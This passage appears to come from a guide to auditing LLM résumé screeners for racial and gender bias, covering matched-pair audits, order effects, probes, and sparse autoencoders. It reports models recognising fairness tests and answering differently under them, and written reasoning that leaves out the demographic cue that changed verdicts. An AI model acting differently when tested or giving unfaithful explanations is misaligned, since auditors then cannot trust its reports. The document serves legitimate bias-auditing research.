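That study used a bare prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested prompts that resemble those an employer might write. They built on two earlier studies in which a warning against discrimination had been enough to remove bias from a model's decisions. They changed the names and pronouns on real résumés from IT workers and put one of four such warnings in every prompt. One warning was a short reminder of the law. Another also told the model not to favour disadvantaged groups.

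In the simple version, the gap between Black and white applicants stayed under 2 points in all four open models. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and text from the company's careers page, and left the warnings in place. Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 points to 11. With details about Meta in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Karvonen and Marks report a maximum gap of 12 points in their summary. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. A gap also appeared when a college affiliation was the only cue to race, and gaps shrank when the researchers edited the open models' activations.

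Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer removed the gap in the three commercial models, but the gap came back when the prompt also said to accept only candidates in the top 10 per cent. For the test with this limit, the researchers had to replace Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the newer model rejected nearly everyone. Someone who had stopped before adding the limit would have wrongly concluded that asking for reasons removes the bias.

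The gaps stayed about as large when Karvonen and Marks deleted the language praising varied backgrounds, which came from Meta's careers page and might have explained the gaps' direction. The direction was also the same when they used details from Palantir and a job in Texas.

Part of the explanation may be that more applicants were close to being rejected in the realistic version. In the simple version, the four open models accepted 86 to 95 per cent of candidates, so a name could change few decisions. In the realistic version, the models accepted 40 to 83 per cent. Similarly, Screener B treats the groups differently only when an applicant's qualification falls in the middle range. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the model that still accepted 83 per cent became biased too.

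### A larger audit that found no gap

In an audit that appeared fifteen months later, in September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models and found no difference between groups that was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They used twelve invented profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and submitted every profile under forty names. Two of the models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B, have open weights. The other three were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model rated the applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions and ranked applications in groups of four. The researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men, in each field and format, for a total of 36 comparisons. The gap in yes-or-no decisions between Black and white applicants was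 0.2 points, and its interval included zero.

The order in which candidates were listed mattered at least as much as their race or gender. In the ranking task, being listed first moved a candidate up by about a tenth of a place. On a common scale, that effect was nearly twice the largest demographic effect, though the data are too noisy to establish that it was larger.

The models could also identify fairness tests. In one task, Vohra and Ravikiran showed them the same profile under four names, one for each racial group. The models ranked all four equal every time, but they did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When later asked what the request had been for, the models picked "a test of fairness" from a list of options every time, and gave that description in 89 per cent of open-ended answers. A tie in such a test is almost no evidence of how the model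 would treat real applicants.

The researchers therefore took their ranking results from groups in which the applications varied in quality, so that the difference in race was less obvious. When the models answered in their own words, they described these as fairness tests only 2 per cent of the time. When they chose from a list, they did so 70 per cent of the time, but they also did so 74 per cent of the time for control groups with no racial difference, so the list itself seems to have prompted the answer.

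The two studies may disagree for several reasons, but for hiring we can largely rule out that the later audit was too insensitive. In yes-or-no decisions it could detect a gap of about half a point, so it would have caught gaps of 6 to 12 points if its applications had produced them.

The models had changed, and Gao and colleagues' results for OpenAI's models suggest that gaps have shrunk since 2024. But both their study and the later one by Vohra and Ravikiran tested Qwen3.5-397B. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black applicants by 1 point, while Vohra and Ravikiran found at most a slight advantage in its ratings. Different materials could explain this, since one team used thousands of job postings and the other used twelve profiles per field. If most of the twelve were clearly good or clearly bad, changing the name could rarely have changed the verdict.

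The difference in prompts seems to me the most important. The later audit used one or two lines of instruction, with no employer, company culture or hiring quota, so it is most like the simple version in Karvonen and Marks, where the gaps were also near zero. The results are therefore compatible. Running the newer models with the company details and the "top 10 per cent" instruction would show whether the gaps have gone or the later prompts failed to bring them out.

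### What a null result allows

Finding no gap is informative only if the auditor can say how large a gap the test would have caught. Suppose all 1,500 pairs in the bookkeeping audit had received matching verdicts. The auditor could then say with 95 per cent confidence that the name would change the verdict in fewer than 0.2 per cent of such pairs, using the standard rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the number of pairs. This would apply only to the names, résumés, prompt and model version tested.

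Small audits are likely to find little bias even if the model is biased. If changing the name changes the verdict in 4 per cent of pairs, as in the example, an auditor needs about 3,100 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 1 percentage point.

Vohra and Ravikiran used two further checks that other auditors could copy. In one, they added artificial disparities to their triage rankings to see whether their analysis would find them. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it couldn't distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero.

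The other check is an equivalence test. The auditor decides in advance how large a gap would matter, then checks whether the data rule out a gap that large. For rankings, the auditors chose 0.067 of a place, the largest gap in an earlier study of charitable aid. In hiring, after collecting extra data, they could rule out any penalty above 0.052. The smallest gap they could reliably detect was 0.132 in lending and 0.232 in triage, so a penalty of 0.067 remained possible in both.

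The choice of 0.067 is debatable because it comes from a different field. For American employment, the auditor might prefer the 1.6 points that Kline and colleagues found among human employers, or a figure from the regulator. A firm that screens a million people might consider even half a point too much, since that means a difference of 5,000 interviews for every million applicants in each group.

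### Answers that depend on the layout

If being listed first can help a candidate, an audit should vary the layout as well as the names. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) proposes a procedure for this, developed for System One decision models. This kind of product appeared in September 2026 with TypeSafe AI's Jev, which already scores job candidates. A program sends the model a description of a situation and a question in a fixed form, such as a choice among options, a score on a scale or a yes-or-no question. The model returns an answer with probabilities, and software typically acts on it without a person checking. The model writes no text, so an auditor has no written reasoning to read.

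Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected 1,638,000 decisions from twelve models on three existing tests of bias. They asked each multiple-choice question twice, with the first two options swapped the second time. Between 0 and 72.6 per cent of choices changed, depending on the model and the topic. One model, Von, never changed an answer, because its developers built it to treat every order of the options alike.

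Yes-or-no questions had a similar problem. One test presented two sentences and asked whether the first was more stereotypical than the second. Qwen3.5-9B, an ordinary language model included for comparison, answered "yes" almost every time. It therefore appeared to recognize the stereotype with a probability of 1.00 when the stereotypical sentence came first and 0.005 when that sentence came second. The average over both orders is about 0.5, which means no preference.

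In hiring, the auditor can separately ask the model "Should we interview this applicant?" and "Should we reject this applicant?" Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for both questions. The first answer implies a 0.9 chance of an interview and the second a 0.1 chance, which average to 0.5. This would show that the firm's screener responds more to the form of the question than to the applicant.

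A fixed lean towards "yes" affects both members of a matched pair, so much of it cancels out when their results are compared. But a strong lean can push every applicant to the same verdict and hide the effect of a name. In a ranked list, the advantage of being first cancels out only if each group appears in each position equally often, as Vohra and Ravikiran arranged.

The next step is to repeat the runs to measure the noise. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues reran ten of their set-ups with the questions shuffled, 0.52 per cent of answers on the main multiple-choice test changed. Swapping the options often had an effect far above this noise floor.

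The last step is to read the model's probabilities as well as its verdicts. On ambiguous questions, where the right answer is "can't tell", Jev gave that answer 99.5 per cent of the time, and its official bias score was close to zero. But when one question asked whether a judge or a line cook speaks proper English, Jev gave "can't tell" a probability of 0.64, the judge 0.36 and the cook zero. Without the "can't tell" option, Jev would presumably choose the judge. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a separate test in which removing that option led the model to pick stereotyped answers with high confidence. Similarly, a "refer to a human" option in a hiring system can mask bias that could affect decisions if the option is removed, as a busy firm might later do.

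These tests ask about groups directly, so they measure associations more than the treatment of applicants. I wouldn't use the scores to predict hiring gaps, but the procedure carries over to hiring. The auditor should also test the system with the same reasoning setting that the firm uses. Reasoning removed the gap in one of Karvonen and Marks' conditions but not in another. Vohra and Ravikiran found that turning it on for two models shrank the small rating advantage for Black applicants, while Tan and colleagues found that asking for explanations may make bias worse.

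### Reasons that leave out the cause

Many language models can write a justification for each verdict, and reading it takes much less work than running thousands of pairs. But these justifications are unreliable as an audit because models often leave out things that affected their decisions, as Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they added something irrelevant to the prompt, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured. The models' answers shifted towards it, and their written reasoning didn't mention it.

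Researchers have since measured this by asking a question with and without a hint, keeping the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and counting how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint. When Chen and colleagues did this in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young repeated the test on twelve open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and found rates from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

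The reasoning a model writes before its answer can also reveal more than the answer does. Using a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the preliminary reasoning, against 28.6 per cent of the final answers. A firm that keeps only the final explanation discards the more informative text. These figures are rough, however. When Young earlier used three automatic methods to classify the same 10,276 cases, their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

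Whether a model acknowledges an influence also depends on the kind of influence. In a study by Cornish and Rogers that Young summarizes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. An applicant's race is different from both kinds of hint, and many hiring prompts forbid the model to use it.

Karvonen and Marks tested this case. They gave Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning on, the Meta details and told it that there were more than 200 applicants for 20 interviews. The model accepted 39 per cent of candidates, and its interview rate was 10 to 11 points higher for Black and female candidates. The verdict changed with the demographic cue for 63 résumés, but the written reasoning never mentioned race or gender as a factor for any of them. Karvonen and Marks also searched the shorter justifications that three models gave in other biased conditions,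 both by keyword and with GPT-4o, and again found no such mention.

One of the 63 résumés came from an IT specialist with a military career. It got an interview under the name Tamika Williams, on the grounds that the experience was all in government but the core skills were transferable. The same résumé was rejected under the name Todd Baker, on the grounds that this background and a dated résumé format "might not put him in the top tier". A recruiter who saw only Todd Baker's file would find an ordinary rejection with fair-sounding reasons.

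Some of the 63 changes may have been random, in which case there was no influence for the reasoning to omit. But random changes would fall equally in both directions, and the 63 changes produced a gap of at least 10 points.

If the model's reasoning cites race as a factor, that is good evidence of a problem, but if it doesn't, we learn very little. An auditor can still test the reasons the model gives. For example, if the model rejects Todd Baker for lack of cloud experience, the auditor can add some to his résumé and see whether the verdict changes. The auditor can also count, over many pairs of résumés, how often the model treats "government background" as a serious objection under each name. If it does so more often for Todd than for Tamika, the name is affecting the reasons as well as the verdict.

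### Answers settled before the reasoning

A model may leave out the cause of its answer without hiding it, because it may have settled on the answer before writing most of the reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from their activations while the models were still reasoning. On easy questions that mainly tested recall, the probes could predict the answer far earlier than a monitor that read the text. Stopping the model once the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80 per cent, with similar accuracy. On hard science questions it cut the text by at most 30 per cent, and the reasoning seemed to contribute to the answer.

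Karvonen and Marks suspect that screening résumés is more like the easy questions, because a model can easily write a plausible case for either verdict. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives an example of how little a model's written reasoning can affect its answer. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, agreed with a suggested answer 37 per cent of the time when it hadn't seen the suggestion and 95 per cent when it had. When it had seen the suggestion, most of its written steps had no important effect on its final answer.

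The studies reviewed in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) find that models trained to reason at length acknowledge influences more often than models without that training, but are still far from reliable. It is doubtful that this will improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Together with Lindsey's account of Claude Mythos 5.2, which solves more problems without writing out the steps, this suggests that the newest models leave more of their reasoning unwritten. Young's result for DeepSeek's newer model is some evidence to the contrary, but it concerns how often a model mentions a hint, not how much it can work out silently.

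For an auditor who can run the model, the pairs with different verdicts are the best place to look for what the text omits. Tamika Williams's application and Todd Baker's differ by only a few tokens, so whatever changed the verdict from "yes" to "no" had to pass through the activations between those tokens and the answer.

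## Testing whether the model has inferred a protected attribute

A matched-pair test can show that Tamika Williams gets an interview and Todd Baker doesn't, but not why. The names suggest different sexes as well as different races, and the model may have inferred either, both or neither. An auditor who knows in advance which inference to look for can test for it fairly simply by collecting the model's activations on résumés whose group is already known, finding a direction that separates the groups, and checking whether that direction also separates new résumés.

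### Finding the direction

The auditor first has to decide where in the model to look. At the position of the name, the activation may encode only that "Julia" is a woman's name. At the last position, where the model produces its answer, the same information is much closer to the decision.

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, looked for representations of applicants' race in two small open models. Their admissions and hiring prompts gave an applicant's qualifications and a name, which was the only cue to race. They searched every layer at fourteen positions in the prompt, eleven around the name and three at the end. Gemma 2B represented race strongly at the final position, most clearly at layer 10 of 18 for admissions and layer 12 for hiring.

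Running many tests is a bigger problem here than in the outcome audit, because eighteen layers and fourteen positions give 252 combinations. Suppose there is nothing to find, and the auditor tests each combination on 200 résumés. A single test would usually land within 7 points of 50 per cent accuracy, but the best of 252 independent tests would reach about 60 per cent. The auditor should therefore choose the layer and position with one set of résumés and report the accuracy on another. Karvonen and Marks avoided the choice by averaging activations over all positions and calculating a separate direction for every layer.

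The auditor next runs labeled inputs through the model and saves the activations. The matched pairs from the outcome audit can serve as these inputs, since the auditor knows which copy of each résumé has a woman's name.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Two résumés with women's names give (3, 6) and (5, 4), and two with men's names give (0, 2) and (2, 0). The women's average is (4, 5) and the men's is (1, 1), so

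difference vector = (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4)

This vector has length 5, and dividing by the length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The auditor projects a new activation onto this direction by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If J. Moreno's résumé gives (4, 3), its projection is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. The men's average projects to 1.4 and the women's to 6.4, so the midpoint is 3.9, and J. Moreno falls on the women's side. Her résumé gives no first name, so the model must have relied on something else, presumably the women's rugby team.

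A probe learns its direction by trial and correction. The usual kind, a logistic probe, calculates

probability of "woman" = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. w·h is the same multiply-and-add as before. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. With weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and a constant of −3.9, J. Moreno's activation scores 0.9, which gives a probability of 71 per cent. This probability describes how well her activation fits the probe's categories, not the model's confidence that she is a woman.

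A difference vector includes everything that differs on average between the two groups, whether or not it helps to tell them apart. A probe can give no weight to numbers that don't help, but it can also fit accidental patterns in the data, which are plentiful because real activations have thousands of numbers. With 5,000 numbers per activation and 1,000 résumés, a probe can nearly always separate its training examples perfectly, even if the auditor labeled them by tossing a coin, so only its accuracy on new examples is informative.

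### What a good or bad score can mean

The new examples should have names that were not in the probe's training data. If Julia and James appear in both sets, the probe can score well by memorizing names, without relying on anything the model inferred. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a further check called a control task. Here, the auditor would give each name a random label, train the same kind of probe on those labels, and test it on new résumés with the same names. If this second probe predicts the random labels nearly as well as the first predicts gender, then this kind of probe can memorize names, and the first probe's score is weak evidence about the model.

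A simpler possibility is that the text gives the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe with a classifier that gets only the surface of the input, such as its words and letter sequences. The useful figure is how much of the remaining room the probe fills:

share of headroom = (probe score − text score) / (best possible score − text score)

Garg applied this to earlier work on whether models represent the truth of a statement. The text classifier was already 97 to 99 per cent accurate on statements comparing the sizes of numbers, so a successful probe proved little. But when Garg trained it on these statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 49 per cent, no better than chance. The published probes reached 97 per cent on that test, closing 94 per cent of the gap between the text classifier's accuracy and a perfect score.

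A hiring audit should likewise test the probe on prompts with a different layout and wording. Nguyen and Tan were able to reduce Gemma's bias on hiring prompts by using the part of its activations that carried race in admissions prompts. But this approach could fail when they reworded the admissions prompt or stated the applicant's race outright, and results were weaker still for the other model, Llama 3.2 3B. If an auditor learns a direction from one prompt and finds nothing along it in another, the model may still be making the inference.

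Besides race and sex, names can indicate age and family wealth, because they go in and out of fashion and some are more common among richer families. If the white names in the training set belong mostly to people over fifty and the Black names to people under thirty, a "race" direction will partly be an age direction. The auditor can choose names that balance the groups on these other traits, then project two sets of white names, one old-fashioned and one recent, onto the direction. If the direction also separates these two sets, it isn't purely about race.

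A low score can mislead too, because a linear probe can only distinguish groups that a straight boundary separates. Suppose the women's activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the men's are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so the difference vector is zero, and no straight line separates the women from the men. Yet the groups are easy to tell apart, because the two numbers have the same sign for women and opposite signs for men.

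A linear probe can miss information that is found by a nonlinear probe, which can draw curved boundaries. This happened with the black and white discs in the Othello model. In Garg's comparison, a linear probe did worse than the 80 per cent baseline set by knowing only which player had placed each disc, while a nonlinear probe closed 45 per cent of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy. The auditor could therefore try a nonlinear probe before reporting that a model doesn't represent race. But a more flexible probe is also better at learning the task by itself, so the random-label check matters more.

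### The same inference from names and colleges

A direction that works on a different kind of cue is better evidence of an inference than one that works only on new names. Karvonen and Marks tested this by taking résumés without names and adding one line that listed membership of a college's "Alumni Tech Network". The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly white. They chose colleges of roughly similar standing in the same two cities, Washington and Atlanta.

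When the prompt included details about Meta, this line was enough to make the open models favour candidates from the historically Black colleges. The gap between the groups reached 7.6 points across this test and one with a strict limit on hiring. The researchers then reset the activations to a neutral point along directions for race and gender, which cut the gap to below about 2.5 points. They had calculated these directions from a separate set of short invented scenarios, where names were the main cue.

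If the model had favoured Howard for a reason specific to Howard, a direction learned from names should have made little difference. The result suggests that the model makes the same inference from both kinds of cue, and that this inference then affects its decision.

It remains unclear what the shared inference is. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college may also signal prestige, region and academic focus, and Morehouse is a men's college, so it signals sex as well. They consider the effect of the name-based directions their strongest evidence that race is responsible. But if the names in the scenarios differed in social class as well as race, the directions would include class, and the shared inference might be class. An auditor could learn a separate direction from cues that signal only class, neutralize only that direction, and see whether the gap remains.

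### What chatbots infer about their users

Much of the work on inferred traits concerns the people who talk to chatbots. In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues trained linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socio-economic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. They also built a dashboard that showed users the result and let them change it. Members of the same team later reported directions for the same four traits in several open chatbots (Chen, Wu and colleagues, *What Kind of User Are You?*).

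The 2024 probes were 94 to 98 per cent accurate, but Garg found that a classifier using only the text of the conversations scored 92 to 98 per cent. The conversations were role-played, with users written to reveal the trait being tested, so almost any method could have guessed it. Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents these traits.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, had more control over the cues. They trained probes on opening messages in which users stated their group or gave no information about it. They applied the probes to templated conversations in which users never stated their group but asked about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits stereotypically linked to a particular group. In Gemma 2 9B, the probe labeled the user "Asian" in 98.8 per cent of conversations with stereotypically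 Asian topics and in 7.4 per cent of conversations without stereotypes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6 per cent and zero.

Stereotyped topics could also override what users had said about themselves. When users told Llama their gender and then discussed hobbies associated with another, the probe gave the wrong gender up to 38.6 per cent of the time. Asking the models would have revealed almost none of this, since when users who had not stated their group asked what it was, the answers named the stereotyped group at most 2 per cent of the time.

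Some of the effect may come from the topic alone, since a conversation about miso soup could push activations towards "Asian" without the model inferring anything about the user. But there is some evidence that the models did connect the topic with the user. When asked for a story about "a cultural festival from my culture" after a conversation on stereotypically Asian topics, Llama wrote one with Korean street food and K-pop.

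A probe trained on users' actual traits tests whether the activations contain information about those traits, while a probe trained on the model's own guesses tests what the model has inferred, which may be wrong. The guesses matter more for bias, because the model may treat a man it takes for a woman as it treats women. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, obtains a guess by beginning the chatbot's reply as a Wikipedia-style information box, so that the model must fill in the gender of a user who has described lifting heavy weights at the gym.

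In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters guess 13 traits of users in real conversations, using multiple-choice questions and rotating the order of the options. They trained some probes on these conversations and others, much as Neplenbroek and colleagues had done, on prompts with an explicit cue to each trait. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probes trained on explicit cues scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 at predicting the models' guesses about users in real conversations. The probes trained on real conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on the same task. An auditor who trains a probe on sentences such as "I am a woman" could therefore miss much of what a model infers from an ordinary résumé.

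The probes labeled the average user in these activations male, European and middle-income, but with low confidence. Holmov and colleagues attribute this to the conversations they used. If hiring models have a similar default, a résumé with no cue to sex may fall on the men's side of the midpoint, so an auditor shouldn't assume that removing cues makes the model neutral.

Real users also reveal less about themselves than invented ones. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) used conversations whose users had recorded their demographics. When the language model Kimi guessed users' gender, it scored 58.6, compared with 49.8 for a baseline that always chose the most common group. For age, it scored 50.5, below that baseline's 52.8. Linear probes on Gemma and Llama beat such baselines only in some of the later layers.

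### Race in chest X-rays

Radiologists had generally assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to do it and got AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing. Body-mass index alone gave 0.55 and disease labels at most 0.61, so neither explains the result. The networks still recognized race after the researchers filtered the images until no anatomy was discernible.

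Researchers worried that networks trained to detect disease might pick up race and use it as a shortcut. Gichoya and colleagues had found that they could predict race from the internal features of a disease model. They froze the network, replaced its last layer, and trained only the new layer to predict race, which amounts to training a probe.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, tested how much such a result shows. They applied the same procedure to four networks and measured how well each new layer could identify white, Asian and Black patients.

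| Network under the new layer | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 to 0.80 |
| Trained to detect disease in white patients only | 0.77 to 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 to 0.79 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.67 to 0.75 |

The network trained on photographs had never processed an X-ray, so it couldn't have learned about race from medical data. Its general-purpose features preserved enough of the image for the new layer to find race. The disease model's high score therefore doesn't show that training on disease taught it to recognize race, let alone that it uses race in a diagnosis. An auditor of a language model can run a similar control by training the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights.

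Glocker and colleagues then trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. Race was much easier to predict from this network's features than from those of the ordinary disease model, with an AUC about 0.17 higher, but the network was no better at detecting disease. Race and disease varied along different directions in its features. The researchers found no strong evidence that the ordinary disease model used race, although they warned that their methods could miss weak links.

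There were still differences between groups. At the same threshold, the model trained on one large data set correctly detected pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, in 77 per cent of white patients who had it and 71 per cent of Black patients who had it. Balancing the test data for age, race and how common the disease was barely changed this. Balancing did remove a gap in labeling patients as healthy, so that gap probably came from the make-up of the test data.

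In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how much disease classifiers use patient traits, with 230,697 X-rays and six general-purpose image models. They removed from each model's features the information that a linear formula could use to predict a trait, retrained the disease classifier on what was left, and recorded how much its AUC fell.

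| Trait | AUC for reading the trait | Fall in disease AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The models encoded heart failure least clearly of the three, yet removing it harmed performance by far the most, because heart failure changes how the lungs and heart look. The classifiers' AUC differed between racial groups by an average of 0.069, and removing race barely changed this gap. Kim and colleagues suggest that the gap reflects differences between the groups in how common each condition is and how it appears on the images.

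Other researchers do link encoding to unfairness. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that disease models for X-rays, eye images and skin images all encode demographic traits, and argues that this leads to gaps between groups. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes checking for this link by measuring whether unfairness rises and falls with the strength of the encoding. The results may be compatible, because Kim and colleagues kept their image models fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top, while a network trained from start to finish on disease labels has more opportunity to build race into its predictions.

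Their removal was also only linear, and a small neural network could still predict race from the features afterward with an AUC of 0.91. The simple classifiers in the study could not use this remaining information, but a more complex one might.

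## Searching for inferences nobody thought to test

A probe finds only inferences that the auditor already suspects. Suppose the bookkeeping firm's screener has inferred that J. Moreno is a recent immigrant, or has small children, and marks her down for it. Probes for sex and race would miss this. A name swap could miss it too, because both copies of the résumé would contain whatever led the model to that inference.

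Some tools show what an activation contains without the auditor first specifying what to look for. Sparse autoencoders split the activation into features, the Jacobian lens turns it into a list of words, and natural language autoencoders describe it in sentences. The auditor still has to test the leads these tools produce.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a short list of features. Its encoder takes the activation, x, and calculates a strength for every feature in a large set. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by that strength and adds up the results to rebuild the activation:

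z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z is the list of strengths and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The W's are tables of weights and the b's are constants, all of which the autoencoder learns in training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either absent or present to some degree. Training minimizes

loss = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the reconstructed activation and the original. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them active. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

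Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first feature at strength 5 rebuilds the activation exactly, and so does the second at strength 3 combined with the third at strength 4. If λ is 0.1, the sparsity penalty is 0.5 for the single feature and 0.7 for the pair, so training favours the single feature.

The training loss doesn't reward features for being meaningful to people, so researchers work out what each feature means afterward. They usually show a language model some texts on which the feature is strongly active and some on which it isn't, and ask what the first group has in common.

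For J. Moreno's résumé, the output lists the active features at every token, with their strengths. If 100 features are active at each of 600 tokens, the list has 60,000 entries. The auditor can shorten it by keeping only each feature's highest value anywhere in the résumé, and can then reuse the matched pairs from the outcome audit. For each feature, the auditor subtracts the value for James Moreno's copy from the value for Julia Moreno's, does the same for the other pairs, and ranks the features by the average difference over all 1,500 pairs. A feature for women's names would probably rank first and be of no interest. A feature for childcare further down the list would be worth investigating if neither copy mentions children.

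With 16,000 features, about 800 would pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance, so the auditor should select features using half the pairs and test them on the other half.

The auditor can also rank features by how well they predict "yes" or "no" across all the résumés, which could reveal an inference unrelated to names. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue, as Nanda and colleagues did, that autoencoders are better at this kind of discovery than at detecting a concept someone has named in advance. On 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used an autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers that used the model's own activations. In a test with 500 concepts, four simpler methods did better than autoencoders, including asking a language model whether the concept was present. Peng and colleagues' explanation is that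 a rebuilt activation can't contain more information than the original.

A feature can be less reliable when it is used for discovery, because the auditor can test the idea without it. If a feature suggests that the screener favours applicants who mention volunteering, the auditor can label the résumés for volunteering directly and check whether those labels predict the verdicts, even if the feature misses half the volunteers. In a study of news headlines, this procedure produced more statistically significant hypotheses about what makes people click than asking a language model for hypotheses did. Peng and colleagues propose using it to find out which aspects of an application affect automated hiring decisions, but they don't report a test of that.

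Reading features takes little compute once someone has trained the autoencoder, and free collections of trained autoencoders exist for some open models, including Google's Gemma 2. The main limitation is that an autoencoder can miss concepts its training text rarely covered. One trained on general web text may have no feature for a distinction that matters only in bookkeeping résumés.

### Race features in clinical notes

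Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used autoencoders to look for representations of race in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They ran hospital discharge summaries of Black and white patients through the models, recorded each autoencoder feature's highest value in each summary, and trained a probe to predict the patient's race from those values. Only 4.3 per cent of the summaries mentioned race.

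In both models the most predictive feature was one for references to African Americans. Used alone, its highest value in a summary separated Black from white patients with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. Ahsan and Wallace had named race in advance, but they discovered what the feature responded to by examining the passages on which it was most active. Some mentioned that the patient was Black, and some described conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. Others mentioned cocaine, prison, gunshot wounds or an altercation with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b.

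Ahsan and Wallace also found that published feature labels could be badly wrong for medical text. A feature labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was active on heart valve replacements, and one labelled as relating to highways was active on the word "bypass". They had a language model write new labels from clinical examples, and a hiring auditor would need to do the same with résumés.

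To test whether the race feature affected answers, the researchers strengthened it while the models read 500 descriptions of hospital stays and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed that share by at most 9 points. Race never appeared in the models' written reasons.

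This shows that the feature can affect the answer, but two things weaken the conclusion that the models reason from race to danger. The feature was already active on passages about violence, so strengthening it may have added something like "violence" directly. The comparison with white patients is also uneven. Ahsan and Wallace couldn't find a feature specific to white people in the middle layers, where the candidates were active on any use of the word "white", as in "white blood cell", so they used features from later layers instead.

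In a simple task, the smaller model invented patients with a history of cocaine abuse, and 88 per cent of them were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64 per cent, and setting the feature to zero reduced it to 46 per cent.

Removing race features had almost no effect in more realistic tasks. Ahsan and Wallace made two versions of each hospital note and pain-treatment case, one with a Black patient and one with a white patient, and compared the models' decision margins. The margins differed by race in all five combinations of task and model, by 0.15 to 0.51. Setting all the race features they could find to zero (seven in one model, nine in the other) changed the margins by less than 3 per cent. It shrank the racial gap slightly in two combinations and left it unchanged in three. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race shrank the gap in four.

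Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in long notes the models spread information about race across many features that also represent medical facts. An auditor who finds one convincing race feature therefore can't assume that it contains all the model's information about race. A search may also find no usable feature, as in Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage study.

### The Jacobian lens

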